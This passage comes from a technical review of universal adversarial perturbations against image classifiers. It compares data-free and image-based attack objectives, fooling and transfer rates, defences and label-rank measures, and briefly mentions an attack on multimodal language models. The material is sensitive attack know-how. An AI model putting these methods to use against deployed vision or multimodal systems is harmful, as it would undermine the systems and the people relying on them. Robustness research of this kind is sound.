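| GoogLeNet | 71.44 | 45.87 |
| ResNet-152 | 37.3 | 45.96 |

In the re-run, VGG-16 is easier to fool than AlexNet, and GoogLeNet is about as hard as ResNet-152. Different weights, different artificial inputs or both could explain the change. Only the low fooling rate on ResNet-152 appears in both versions, so the attack's apparent weakness on VGG networks is not a reliable finding. The re-run also shows that a difference of a few points between papers is weak evidence.

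### A confidence loss on synthetic images

The early comparisons pit an activation loss without images against a label-based attack that needs them. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, gave the confidence loss something to work on by extracting images from the network's own weights. Their method has two stages:

1. In the first stage, the attacker starts from random pixel values and changes them to raise the logit of a chosen class. The result, a "class impression", doesn't look like a photograph, but it contains recognisable patterns of the class in many places and orientations. The attacker rotates, crops and recolours the picture slightly during the search and adds noise, so that the impression also holds up under small changes. The search stops when the network's confidence reaches a value drawn at random between 0.55 and 0.99, which yields a mixture of easy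 and hard examples.
2. In the second stage, the attacker uses ten impressions of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as training images for a generator of perturbations. The generator and its loss closely resemble NAG's.

The first stage raises the logit instead of the probability because softmax makes the probability depend on the logits of all classes. The probability of "squirrel monkey" can rise just because other logits fall, and the resulting picture need not contain any monkey-like patterns.

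The attack fooled CaffeNet on 89.04 per cent of images, VGG-F on 92.37, GoogLeNet on 75.28, VGG-16 on 71.59, VGG-19 on 72.84 and ResNet-152 on 60.72. (A second table in the same paper gives 69.45 for VGG-19. This may be a copying error, since it is also the rate at which the VGG-19 perturbations fool VGG-16.) All six rates are higher than GD-UAP's with the range prior, by less than one point on VGG-F, 8 points on both VGG-16 and VGG-19, and 23 points on ResNet-152. The average transfer rate between the six networks is 56.1 per cent, compared with 45.1 for GD-UAP.

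A generator trained against CaffeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 together transferred better still. It fooled the other three networks on 68.52 per cent of images on average, compared with 52 to 61 per cent for generators trained against CaffeNet, VGG-16 or ResNet-152 alone.

Nayak and colleagues later refined the synthetic images. A class impression is optimized for a single class, whereas their "data impressions" are optimized to match a set of softmax probabilities, drawn from a distribution that reflects which classes the network represents as similar. They report that perturbations made using data impressions fool networks more often than those made using class impressions.

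In 2018, then, a confidence loss had the better results even without real images. But the class-impression attack differs from GD-UAP in its loss, its much richer inputs and its use of a generator instead of a single optimised perturbation, so we can't tell from the result which of these produced the gain. Mopuri and colleagues did not run the obvious control, which was to use GD-UAP's loss on class impressions.

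### Separating the objective from the input

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, supply part of the missing evidence. Their attack, which later papers call Cosine-UAP, uses the cosine loss on the logits. Because this loss names no class, it accepts any input. Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed and changed only the artificial images:

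| Artificial images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 82.6 | 40.3 | 72.3 | 64.4 | 47.2 | 61.4 |
| Flat images | 80.0 | 39.9 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 29.9 | 62.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 89.5 | 48.7 | 76.1 | 75.4 | 49.9 | 67.9 |
| Jigsaw patterns, one frequency | 89.1 | 78.6 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 62.9 | 79.4 |
| Jigsaw patterns, varied frequency | 91.1 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 86.8 | 65.4 | 84.1 |

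The jigsaw patterns imitate two properties of photographs: neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and a picture contains both coarse and fine detail. Replacing Gaussian noise with jigsaws of varied frequency raises the average fooling rate by 16 points, and the rate on GoogLeNet by 39.

The Gaussian row also revises the conclusion from the first GoogLeNet test, because it shows that an output-based attack can be useful even with noise. An output loss on noise reaches a fooling rate of 48.7 per cent on GoogLeNet, compared with 10.56 per cent for the original algorithm.

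Changing the loss while keeping Gaussian noise has a smaller and less consistent effect. Cosine-UAP on noise averages 67.9 per cent on these five networks, and GD-UAP with the range prior averages 64.7. The cosine loss leads by 2 to 13 points on four networks but trails by 23 on GoogLeNet. Against the re-run of GD-UAP, which averages 70.9 per cent, the cosine loss leads on GoogLeNet and trails on both VGG networks. (Liu and colleagues print an average of 64.65 for the re-run, but their five rates average 70.9.) Neither objective is consistently better on noise, whereas the better input raises the cosine loss's fooling rate on every network.

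Zhang and colleagues also found that in VGG-16, a universal perturbation affects the logits and most earlier layers, especially the deep ones, more than the photograph does. This may explain why the input matters so much. Noise and flat images contain few of the shapes and textures that activate a trained network, so a perturbation can probably dominate them without becoming strong enough to dominate a photograph. Jigsaws are harder to dominate during the search.

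### TRM-UAP and PSP-UAP

Attacks on activations have since improved by using better inputs. TRM-UAP combines an objective based on the ratio of positive to negative activations with artificial images that mix Gaussian noise and jigsaws. The images start simple and become more complex during the search, because Liu and colleagues found that starting with complex patterns makes it hard for the optimisation to converge.

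The ratio also affects how often the attack fools a network. With the same layers in the positive term, adding the negative term raised fooling rates by about 8 to 18 points for perturbations made on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet. Since the rest of the attack stayed the same, this is some of the clearest evidence that the form of an activation loss matters.

PSP-UAP uses enlarged crops of the unfinished perturbation, mixed with noise, in place of real images. Lee and colleagues had noticed that DenseNet-121 classified one such perturbation as a "safe", but classified parts of it as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". A perturbation can therefore contain patterns of several classes.

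Lee and colleagues also used these crops in GD-UAP and TRM-UAP on ResNet-152, and the average fooling rate of both attacks rose. Rotating, rescaling or shuffling the inputs raised it further, although the same operations lowered it when the inputs were plain noise. As with the cosine loss, the attacker gains by replacing noise with more structured inputs, without changing the loss.

The next table compares white-box fooling rates on the five networks that most of these papers share. The last column is the average rate when the attacker makes the perturbation on one of the five and uses it against another. AT-UAP-U, the image-free version of a 2022 attack that combines image-specific and universal perturbations, applies them to random noise. Cosine-UAP uses jigsaws. The two earliest attacks used CaffeNet in place of AlexNet.

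| Attack | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | White-box average | Transfer average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP, range prior (2018) | 87.02 | 63.08 | 64.67 | 37.3 | 71.44 | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| Class impressions (2018) | 89.04 | 71.59 | 72.84 | 60.72 | 75.28 | 73.9 | 55.4 |
| Cosine-UAP (2021) | 91.07 | 89.48 | 86.81 | 65.35 | 87.57 | 84.1 | – |
| AT-UAP-U (2022) | 96.66 | 94.50 | 92.85 | 73.15 | 82.60 | 88.0 | 59.3 |
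| TRM-UAP (2023) | 93.53 | 94.30 | 91.35 | 67.46 | 85.32 | 86.4 | 60.0 |
| PSP-UAP (2025) | 91.77 | 96.26 | 94.65 | 85.65 | 81.43 | 90.0 | 70.4 |

PSP-UAP, an activation attack, has the highest white-box average, but its lead comes entirely from ResNet-152. On the other four networks, AT-UAP-U, TRM-UAP and PSP-UAP average between 91.0 and 91.7 per cent. Cosine-UAP averages 88.7 per cent on those four but has the highest fooling rate on GoogLeNet. Attacks on the output and attacks on the activations therefore perform similarly on most of these networks once the attacker has reasonable artificial inputs.

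PSP-UAP's fooling rate of 85.65 per cent on ResNet-152 shows that an attacker with activations and no photographs can do better than GD-UAP's low rates on that network.

The term "data-free" applies somewhat loosely to these results. The attacks optimise the perturbation without real images, but Lee and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet training photographs to choose the number of crops and the strength of the rotations, rescaling and shuffling. This probably helped them only modestly, because their fooling rates changed little over a wide range of settings.

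### Transfer between architectures

PSP-UAP gains more in transfer than in white-box attacks. Its transfer average is 10 points above TRM-UAP's, while its white-box average is less than 4 points higher. The rates depend heavily on both networks involved:

| PSP-UAP perturbation made on | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91.77 | 76.56 | 74.07 | 49.20 | 66.00 |
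| VGG-16 | 50.40 | 96.26 | 92.60 | 74.10 | 64.89 |
| VGG-19 | 48.93 | 94.55 | 94.65 | 67.13 | 58.83 |
| ResNet-152 | 58.82 | 88.59 | 87.35 | 85.65 | 76.00 |
| GoogLeNet | 65.22 | 78.43 | 79.26 | 57.63 | 81.43 |

Perturbations transfer almost perfectly between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have nearly the same design. ResNet-152, which was GD-UAP's worst surrogate, is now the best. Its perturbations fool the other four networks on 77.7 per cent of images on average, and they fool VGG-16 more often than they fool ResNet-152. AlexNet, an easy target in the white-box tests, is the hardest to fool with perturbations made on other networks, perhaps because its few layers and large filters respond to different patterns.

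Lee and colleagues also compared PSP-UAP with TRM-UAP on four other convolutional networks. In white-box attacks, PSP-UAP had the higher fooling rate on all four: 90.39 per cent against 73.07 on MobileNet-v3, a small network for phones, 85.81 against 70.10 on DenseNet-121, 77.60 against 73.26 on ResNet-50, and 65.38 against 64.22 on Inception-v3. Transfer among the four averaged 56.1 per cent for PSP-UAP and 45.0 for TRM-UAP, both well below their averages for the five older networks.

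These figures may understate how well TRM-UAP performs. Lee and colleagues had to choose its settings for the four networks themselves, and on MobileNet-v3 its white-box rate fell from 79.71 to 73.07 per cent when they raised the limit on the perturbation from 8 to 10. A thorough search should never do worse with the higher limit, because it allows every perturbation that the lower one does.

Defences reduce the fooling rates sharply. PSP-UAP perturbations made on ResNet-152 fooled two adversarially trained networks on only 19.8 and 13.1 per cent of images. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, was less effective, lowering the rate on ResNet-152 itself from 85.65 to 58.61 per cent.

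A perturbation's ability to transfer seems to come partly from its texture, whatever loss the attacker used. *Texture Re-scalable* (2024) restricts the search to a small tile and repeats it across the whole image. In tests on eight convolutional networks and four datasets, this raised fooling rates and transfer for four existing universal attacks, including some that use no data.

Zhang and colleagues added a plain checkerboard to every image, without using data, a surrogate model or an objective to optimise. On average, eight ImageNet networks classified only 25.3 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 67.3 per cent under uniform noise of the same strength. Vertical stripes lowered accuracy to 32.3 per cent. The perturbation limit was about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, two and a half times the usual one, so these results aren't comparable with the fooling rates above. They do suggest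 that a data-free attack should have to outperform a repeated pattern, as well as random noise, before its success is attributed to its objective.

### Vision transformers

Almost all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Lee and colleagues added a small test with two recent architectures: ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that uses some design choices from transformers, and DeiT3, a vision transformer. The last column gives the average for AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet.

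| Made on | Attack | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT3 | Five older networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | TRM-UAP | 40.71 | 10.10 | 34.67 |
| ConvNeXt-B | PSP-UAP | 86.57 | 13.94 | 59.49 |
| DeiT3 | TRM-UAP | 14.18 | 6.73 | 36.01 |
| DeiT3 | PSP-UAP | 19.98 | 9.54 | 43.05 |

PSP-UAP works as well on ConvNeXt-B as on the older networks, so a modern design doesn't by itself protect a network. Both attacks fail on DeiT3. Even a PSP-UAP perturbation made with full access to DeiT3's weights changes DeiT3's label on fewer than one image in ten, although it fools the five older networks on 43 per cent of images.

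Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to both attacks being designed for convolutional networks. The attacks' loss measures the activations of convolutional layers, and a standard vision transformer has only one such layer, which cuts the image into patches. However, perturbations made on ConvNeXt-B, where the loss works well, hardly affect DeiT3 either, so the transformer may also be harder to fool with a universal perturbation of this size. Attacking DeiT3 with an output loss such as the cosine, using the same artificial images, would help to distinguish these explanations.

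## Which objective fools more when the attacker has images?

An attacker with photographs can use either kind of objective. Published fooling rates don't show which works better, because most attacks differ in their optimiser, number of steps and stopping rule as well as their loss. Weng and colleagues removed most of these differences by training universal attacks with six losses in the same two procedures.

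### Six losses in the same procedures

In the first procedure, which Weng and colleagues call noise-based, the attacker optimises a single perturbation directly. In the second, the attacker trains a generator that computes a perturbation from each image. Both use the Adam optimiser, 20,000 images in batches of 20, five passes through them and the usual limit of 10. Weng and colleagues count the generator as universal because it works on any image once trained, but its perturbations vary from image to image, so only the noise-based results are comparable with the universal perturbations discussed so far.

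Five of the six losses use the network's output: the cosine between clean and perturbed logits, the margin, the cross-entropy of the predicted label, the relative cross-entropy, and the cross-entropy of the least likely class. The sixth is GD-UAP's product of layer activation norms, which the attacker computes on photographs with the perturbation added. The comparison therefore tests whether making activations large works as well as attacking the output. It does not include a loss that measures the distance from the clean activations, or one that distinguishes between units, as the Feature Disruptive Attack does.

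The table gives fooling rates in per cent for attacks trained on ImageNet photographs. The white-box columns show the average rate on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. The transfer columns show the average rate on DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 for attacks made on the network named in the heading.

| Loss | Noise-based: white-box | Noise-based: transfer from ResNet-50 | Noise-based: transfer from VGG-19 | Generator: white-box | Generator: transfer from ResNet-50 | Generator: transfer from VGG-19 |
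|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer norms (GD-UAP) | 89.97 | 35.09 | 45.30 | 92.18 | 73.68 | 47.28 |
| Logit cosine | 96.11 | 71.32 | 64.07 | 95.59 | 73.33 | 56.76 |
| Margin | 88.25 | 57.03 | 43.59 | 97.91 | 76.05 | 49.27 |
| Cross-entropy | 94.21 | 59.93 | 52.79 | 98.95 | 77.63 | 60.82 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 94.20 | 61.53 | 50.72 | 98.49 | 74.06 | 60.14 |
| Least likely class | 87.93 | 57.27 | 51.96 | 87.77 | 70.51 | 58.41 |

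Weng and colleagues name the logit cosine as the best loss overall for untargeted attacks. It has the best result in every noise-based column, but cross-entropy does better with a generator.

The activation loss trails the cosine by 6 points in the noise-based white-box tests, and nearly all of that gap comes from ResNet-50, where the activation loss reaches 78.48 per cent, against 94.75 for the cosine. On VGG-16 and VGG-19 it reaches 95.81 and 95.63 per cent, within two points of the cosine. Weng and colleagues attribute the difference to ResNet-50's residual connections. GD-UAP's earlier results on ResNet-152 were also poor, which fits this explanation.

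The VGG results also show how much the rest of the attack matters. When Mopuri and colleagues used the same loss on real images in 2018, they fooled VGG-16 on 77.77 per cent of images and VGG-19 on 75.51 per cent. The newer procedure's rates are 18 and 20 points higher, a bigger gain than an attacker would get by switching from the worst loss in the white-box columns to the best.

The activation loss does much worse in transfer. Noise-based perturbations made on ResNet-50 with the layer norms fool other networks about half as often as those made with the cosine. For VGG-19, a rate of 90.77 per cent on the closely related VGG-16 raises the average to 45.30 per cent; the rates on the other three networks lie between 26 and 37 per cent. But a generator trained on ResNet-50 with the layer norms transfers as well as one trained with the cosine, so the loss can produce perturbations that transfer,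 at least when they adapt to each image.

### The margin loss, GoogLeNet and defences

Weng and colleagues describe the margin loss as consistently strong. Their figures support this for the generator, but the noise-based margin attack has a lower white-box average than the activation loss. A margin loss did better in 2020, when Zhang and colleagues used one in the procedure that Weng and colleagues later adopted. It fooled VGG-16 on 94.30 per cent of images and VGG-19 on 94.98, compared with 88.75 and 88.68 in the newer test. The floor on the loss may explain the difference, because a small required lead would end the search early.

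The margin loss has a clearer advantage in targeted attacks. In white-box tests, noise-based perturbations made with this loss moved an average of 78.09 per cent of images to the target class across eight target classes, compared with about 76.6 per cent for cross-entropy and relative cross-entropy. When the attacker made the perturbations on ResNet-50 and used them against three other networks, the rates were 11.80 per cent for the margin loss, 8.55 per cent for cross-entropy and 7.94 per cent for relative cross-entropy. Weng and colleagues did not test an activation loss in these targeted attacks. GD-UAP's norms would need an additional term to target a class.

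GoogLeNet was the hardest network to fool with perturbations made on ResNet-50, whichever loss the attacker used. With the cosine loss, the noise-based fooling rate was 57.54 per cent on GoogLeNet, 69.73 on DenseNet-121, 77.08 on ResNet-18 and 80.94 on VGG-16. Weng and colleagues suggest that designers of robust networks should look at GoogLeNet's inception modules. But with perturbations made on VGG-19, DenseNet-121 was slightly harder to fool than GoogLeNet for two of the six losses.

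Defences change the ranking of the losses. Weng and colleagues took perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them against defended versions of the same network:

| Noise-based attack, ImageNet images | Purifier network | Training on stylised and ordinary images | Adversarial training (weaker L∞ version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer norms | 46.47 | 28.84 | 14.34 |
| Logit cosine | 23.19 | 74.43 | 16.74 |
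| Cross-entropy | 17.91 | 66.18 | 16.20 |

The purifier, a separate network that tries to remove the perturbation before classification, works much better against the two output losses than against the layer norms. Stylised training, which repaints photographs in the style of artworks to make a network rely less on texture, has the opposite effect. Adversarial training leaves little difference between the losses, because none of them succeeds often.

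### Does a confidence loss need images from the right dataset?

Many attackers who lack a network's training images can still find other photographs. In the GD-UAP paper, Mopuri and colleagues argue that this doesn't help much, because an attack that pushes images across class boundaries needs images from the network's training distribution. As evidence, they ran the original universal algorithm on the wrong dataset, attacking ImageNet networks with Places-205 scenes and Places-205 networks with ImageNet photographs. Mopuri and Garg had introduced this experiment with Fast Feature Fool. The table compares the results with those of the two data-free activation attacks.

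| Network | Images for the original algorithm | Original algorithm (%) | Fast Feature Fool (%) | GD-UAP, range prior (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet, trained on ImageNet | Places-205 | 73.09 | 80.92 | 87.02 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet | Places-205 | 28.17 | 56.44 | 71.44 |
| CaffeNet, trained on Places-205 | ImageNet | 77.21 | 87.61 | 88.61 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on Places-205 | ImageNet | 52.53 | 78.08 | 83.37 |

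Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used ImageNet photographs to fool the ImageNet versions of CaffeNet and GoogLeNet on 93.3 and 78.9 per cent of images. The rates with Places-205 were 20 points lower on CaffeNet and 51 points lower on GoogLeNet. The GoogLeNet difference is uncertain because the algorithm's rate on that network varies a lot between implementations. Two later groups that ran it with 10,000 ImageNet photographs obtained 74.51 and 55.01 per cent.

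Mopuri and Garg also ran a test that varied the network instead of the attacker's images. They made perturbations on ImageNet networks and used them against the same architectures trained on Places-205. The original algorithm's fooling rates changed by 30.05 points on CaffeNet, 18.89 on VGG-16 and 24.50 on GoogLeNet, while Fast Feature Fool's changed by 18.59, 3.96 and 6.10. Fast Feature Fool's rates had less room to fall, since they started lower (47.10 per cent on VGG-16, against 78.3 for the original algorithm). But its changes were also smaller as a share of the starting rate, at 8 to 23 per cent compared with 24 to 32. If all the changes were falls, the original algorithm's data-driven perturbations still fooled the Places-205 networks more often, at roughly 63, 59 and 54 per cent compared with 62, 43 and 50.

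Later experiments suggest that the problem in the first test comes from the 2017 algorithm, not from output losses in general. Weng and colleagues repeated all their attacks with photographs from COCO, an object-detection dataset. In the noise-based white-box tests, this changed the average fooling rate by less than one point for the cosine, cross-entropy, relative cross-entropy and activation losses. The rate for the least likely class fell by 2.5 points. The rate for the margin loss fell much further, from 88.25 to 77.50 per cent.

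COCO is a fairly mild test because its photographs, like many in ImageNet, show everyday objects. Zhang and colleagues had already tested a larger mismatch in 2020 with scenes from Places365. Their attack raises the logit of a target class, and they averaged the results over eight targets. On GoogLeNet, the perturbations changed the label on 77.7 per cent of images when the attacker used ImageNet photographs, 76.8 with COCO, 76.7 with Pascal VOC (another object dataset) and 76.4 with Places365. Across these datasets, the network assigned the target class to between 58.9 and 60.0 per cent of images. White images and Gaussian noise worked less well than photographs.

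Zhang and colleagues explain this with their finding that a universal perturbation influences the logits more than the photograph does. The photograph then acts like noise, so its subject hardly matters. This argument fits a targeted loss best, because that loss pushes every image towards the same class. For their untargeted margin loss, Zhang and colleagues say that the attacker does need the original training data. That loss uses the true label, which a COCO photograph doesn't have for an ImageNet network. Weng and colleagues avoid the problem by using the network's predicted label.

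The margin loss still dropped 11 points in their test, which a missing label can't explain. One possible reason is that a network is less confident about unfamiliar photographs, so a smaller perturbation changes their labels. The original algorithm and the margin loss both stop using an image around the point where its label changes, so each unfamiliar photograph would contribute less to them than to cross-entropy or the cosine. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why these are the two attacks that depend on the dataset.

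### Better optimisation of the same losses

Since 2018, universal attacks that use images have improved mostly through changes to the search. Mopuri and colleagues trained a generator, NAG, with the fooling loss, and it averaged a fooling rate of 87.1 per cent on AlexNet or CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. In 2023, *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* raised this to 95.9 per cent with SGA (stochastic gradient aggregation), which uses an ordinary cross-entropy loss.

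SGA addresses a problem with signed steps, which ignore the size of the gradient. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is 0.70 on one small batch of images and −0.01 on the next. The sign function turns these into +1 and −1, so the two steps cancel, although the evidence for increasing the pixel is much stronger than the evidence for reducing it. In SGA, the attacker takes a series of trial steps on small batches, adds up the unrounded gradients and only then takes the sign. Here the sum is 0.69, so the pixel increases. Larger batches would also make the gradient more stable, but in the SGA experiments, very large batches produced perturbations that worked less well on new images and networks.

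The same experiments compared two output losses, a logit loss and capped cross-entropy, under each optimiser. In white-box tests with ordinary signed steps, the logit loss averaged 92.5 per cent and capped cross-entropy 92.8. With SGA, the averages were 93.5 and 95.3. These differences are smaller than the one between cross-entropy and the activation loss on ResNet-50.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, make the search harder on purpose. For each batch, their attack, DM-UAP, works as follows:

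1. The attacker adjusts a copy of the network's weights slightly, so that the copy classifies the clean images with a lower loss.
2. The attacker then alters the images slightly to lower the loss further.
3. The attacker updates the perturbation to raise the loss on the altered images and the adjusted network.

The permitted adjustments start small and grow during the search. A perturbation that succeeds under these conditions should depend less on the details of one set of weights or images. An attack on VGG-16 took 2 hours 21 minutes with this method, compared with 28 minutes for ordinary signed steps.

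The next table gives the white-box fooling rates from the DM-UAP experiments with 10,000 and 500 ImageNet photographs. SPGD, the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, takes signed steps on capped cross-entropy. AT-UAP, from 2022, alters the images but leaves the weights fixed.

| Attack | Images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original universal attack | 10,000 | 84.28 | 55.01 | 75.36 | 74.77 | 57.36 | 69.4 |
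| SPGD | 10,000 | 96.30 | 86.09 | 92.81 | 92.90 | 90.33 | 91.7 |
| AT-UAP | 10,000 | 96.74 | 92.55 | 96.68 | 95.47 | 92.07 | 94.7 |
| SGA | 10,000 | 96.99 | 90.64 | 97.83 | 96.56 | 92.86 | 95.0 |
| DM-UAP | 10,000 | 97.19 | 93.28 | 98.43 | 97.81 | 92.90 | 95.9 |
| Original universal attack | 500 | 48.67 | 15.91 | 26.67 | 26.09 | 17.97 | 27.1 |
| SPGD | 500 | 89.20 | 55.35 | 73.10 | 65.49 | 18.87 | 60.4 |
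| AT-UAP | 500 | 93.80 | 80.63 | 90.13 | 88.02 | 80.49 | 86.6 |
| SGA | 500 | 94.91 | 68.10 | 92.64 | 90.88 | 43.01 | 77.9 |
| DM-UAP | 500 | 96.13 | 88.07 | 96.78 | 96.55 | 83.92 | 92.3 |

With 10,000 images, the newer attacks have similar fooling rates, all close to the maximum. DM-UAP averages 95.92 per cent, almost the same as the 95.93 per cent that SGA's own paper reports for its best version, which adds momentum. With 500 images, DM-UAP leads SGA by 14 percentage points and AT-UAP by 6.

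More recent universal attacks are hard to compare with those in this table because they have different aims and perturbation limits. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, as the surrogate for targeted attacks on other networks. It reports success rates of 84 to 90 per cent on three networks trained on Caltech-101, a small object dataset, but its published perturbations have limits of 16 and 32.

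NAG provides a small direct comparison between activations and outputs, because the attacker can compute its diversity term at any layer. On VGG-F, the fooling rate averaged 94.80 per cent over ten runs with the fifth convolutional layer, 93.86 with the fourth and 93.57 with the softmax probabilities. The rates varied by only about 0.1 points between runs, so the fifth layer's lead is probably real, but the distance measure also changed, from Euclidean to cosine. Mopuri and colleagues still chose the probabilities because the resulting perturbations looked more varied.

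### How many images does an attack need?

Estimates of the number of images an attack needs vary widely. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 per cent of new images after optimising on 500 photographs, fewer than one for each ImageNet class. NAG's rate on ResNet-152 kept rising up to the largest set that Mopuri and colleagues tried:

| Training images | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
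|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box fooling rate (%) | 61.54 | 73.19 | 78.18 | 87.24 | 91.16 |
| Average transfer to three networks (%) | 39.46 | 45.12 | 51.87 | 62.94 | 67.45 |

Weng and colleagues, by contrast, found that the number of images made little difference on ResNet-50. Even with 100 images, cross-entropy produced high fooling rates in both their procedures. They conclude that universal perturbations depend on the network much more than on the data.

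The 500-image results in the DM-UAP experiments help to reconcile these findings. On ResNet-152, fooling rates with 500 images range from 18 to 84 per cent, depending on the attack. SPGD's rate may collapse there partly because its search is shorter. With batches of 125 and 20 passes through the data, 10,000 images allow 1,600 steps, but 500 images allow only 80 unless the attacker adds more passes. DM-UAP would also get only 80 updates under these settings, though with a different optimiser, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. DM-UAP also alters the images and weights, which probably stops the perturbation from fitting a few photographs too closely.

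*Semantic Router* (2025), which attacks multimodal language models with a single perturbation, shows such overfitting. Against Llava, a version that confines the perturbation to a frame succeeded almost every time on its ten training images but on only 10 per cent of new images. With 50 training images, success on new images rose to 95 per cent. The test set had only 20 images, so these figures represent 2 and 19 successes.

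On convolutional networks, attacks that use an output loss and a few hundred photographs no longer do much better than the best activation attack without photographs. PSP-UAP, the 2025 data-free attack on activations, has an average fooling rate of 90.0 per cent on the five networks in the table above, compared with 92.3 for DM-UAP with 500 images. On ResNet-152, PSP-UAP is slightly ahead, at 85.65 per cent to 83.92. The rates come from separate experiments, so a gap of two points in either direction means little. With 10,000 images, DM-UAP's lead grows to 6 points, most of it on GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

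## Which objective does more damage to a single image?

When an attacker computes a new perturbation for every image, most losses change an undefended network's label almost every time. So when Ganeshan and colleagues tested the Feature Disruptive Attack in 2019, they measured how far each attack moved the label as well as how often the label changed.

### Fooling rates at equal budgets

The experiment compared the feature attack with PGD on three output losses. The first version of PGD raises the cross-entropy of the predicted label, the second attacks the margin, and the third lowers the cross-entropy of the least likely class. All the attacks had full access to the network and used the same size limit, number of steps and step size. The table gives fooling rates in per cent for the tightest budget, which has a size limit of 4 and five steps of size 1. Inception-ResNet-v2 adds shortcuts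 to inception modules, and PNASNet-Large uses building blocks found by an automated search.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | Least likely class | Feature Disruptive Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.90 | 99.90 | 93.80 | 97.80 |
| ResNet-152 | 99.50 | 99.60 | 88.15 | 97.69 |
| Inception-v3 | 99.20 | 99.10 | 89.06 | 99.80 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 94.18 | 94.58 | 74.30 | 99.60 |
| PNASNet-Large | 92.60 | 92.40 | 81.40 | 99.00 |

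The Feature Disruptive Attack trails cross-entropy by about two points on the first two networks and leads by five to six on the last two. Ganeshan and colleagues attribute its lead to gradients that vanish as they pass back from the output of a deep network. Depth can't be the whole reason, because cross-entropy works well on ResNet-152, despite its 152 layers. The lead nearly disappears with a larger budget. With a limit of 8 and ten steps, cross-entropy fools every network on at least 99.3 per cent of images, and the Feature Disruptive Attack fools every network on all images.

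### How far the label moves

Ganeshan and colleagues sort the classes by the network's confidence, before and after the attack, and record two ranks. The new label's old rank is the position that the new prediction held on the clean image. The old label's new rank is the position to which the original prediction falls. In an invented example with five classes, three attacks on a photograph of a beagle all change the label, but by very different amounts:

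| | Classes in order of confidence | New label's old rank | Old label's new rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | beagle, basset, fox, sofa, lorry | – | – |
| First attack | basset, beagle, fox, sofa, lorry | 2 | 2 |
| Second attack | lorry, beagle, basset, fox, sofa | 5 | 2 |
| Third attack | sofa, lorry, fox, basset, beagle | 4 | 5 |

The first attack only changes the label from one dog breed to a similar one. The second produces a severe misclassification but leaves "beagle" as the runner-up. The third changes the label to a very different class and also removes the evidence for the original label.

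On ImageNet the ranks run from 1 to 1,000. These are the averages at the tightest budget:

| Attack | Inception-v3: new label's old rank | Inception-v3: old label's new rank | VGG-16: new label's old rank | VGG-16: old label's new rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.73 | 524.65 | 57.26 | 308.34 |
| Margin | 21.95 | 63.86 | 6.17 | 29.19 |
| Least likely class | 599.49 | 92.45 | 539.92 | 217.98 |
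| Feature Disruptive Attack | 549.57 | 669.31 | 433.33 | 455.26 |

A new label drawn at random from the other 999 classes would have an average old rank of 501. The Feature Disruptive Attack comes close to that on both networks, so its new labels have little to do with the network's original ranking. Cross-entropy pushes the old label down but usually replaces it with a related class. The margin attack scores lowest on both measures because its objective has a floor at a lead of zero, which leaves nothing to gain from continuing once the label has changed.

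The least-likely loss aims directly at a high value of the first measure, and with a larger budget it gets one. With a limit of 16 and 20 steps, its new labels have an average old rank above 980 on all five networks, compared with 571 to 771 for the Feature Disruptive Attack. The latter keeps its lead on the second measure, at 726 to 926 against 358 to 645. (For the limit of 8, the supplement to the paper contains two sets of new-label ranks for the Feature Disruptive Attack. One nearly repeats the figures for the least-likely loss and is probably a copying error.)

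An output loss can also push the old label far down the ranking. In *Supplementary for FDA*, Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu changed the margin attack so that it raises the least likely class. With a limit of 8 on Inception-v3, the old label's average rank after this attack was 699, compared with 768 for the Feature Disruptive Attack, although the new label's rank before the attack was only 128. They did not try a loss that lowers the predicted label and raises the least likely class in fixed proportions.

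Both measures have limits. The averages cover only images whose label changed, so an attack is not penalised for failing on the hardest images. Classes ranked 300th and 600th usually both have probabilities near zero, so the difference between those ranks may have little practical effect. The difference between second and 300th matters more, for example in a system that shows users the five most likely labels.

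### What remains in the deep layers

Ganeshan and colleagues explain the low ranks of output attacks by what these attacks leave behind in the network's features. Their evidence comes from feature inversion, which reconstructs a picture from the activations of one layer. Given the activations a(x + δ) of an attacked image, they search for a new image x′ that minimises

distance(a(x′), a(x + δ)) + λR(x′),

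where R penalises pictures with unnaturally large differences between neighbouring pixels. Many pictures can produce almost the same deep activations, and an unaided search tends to fill the picture with fine noise. Ganeshan and colleagues therefore strengthen the coarse patterns in the gradient at each step.

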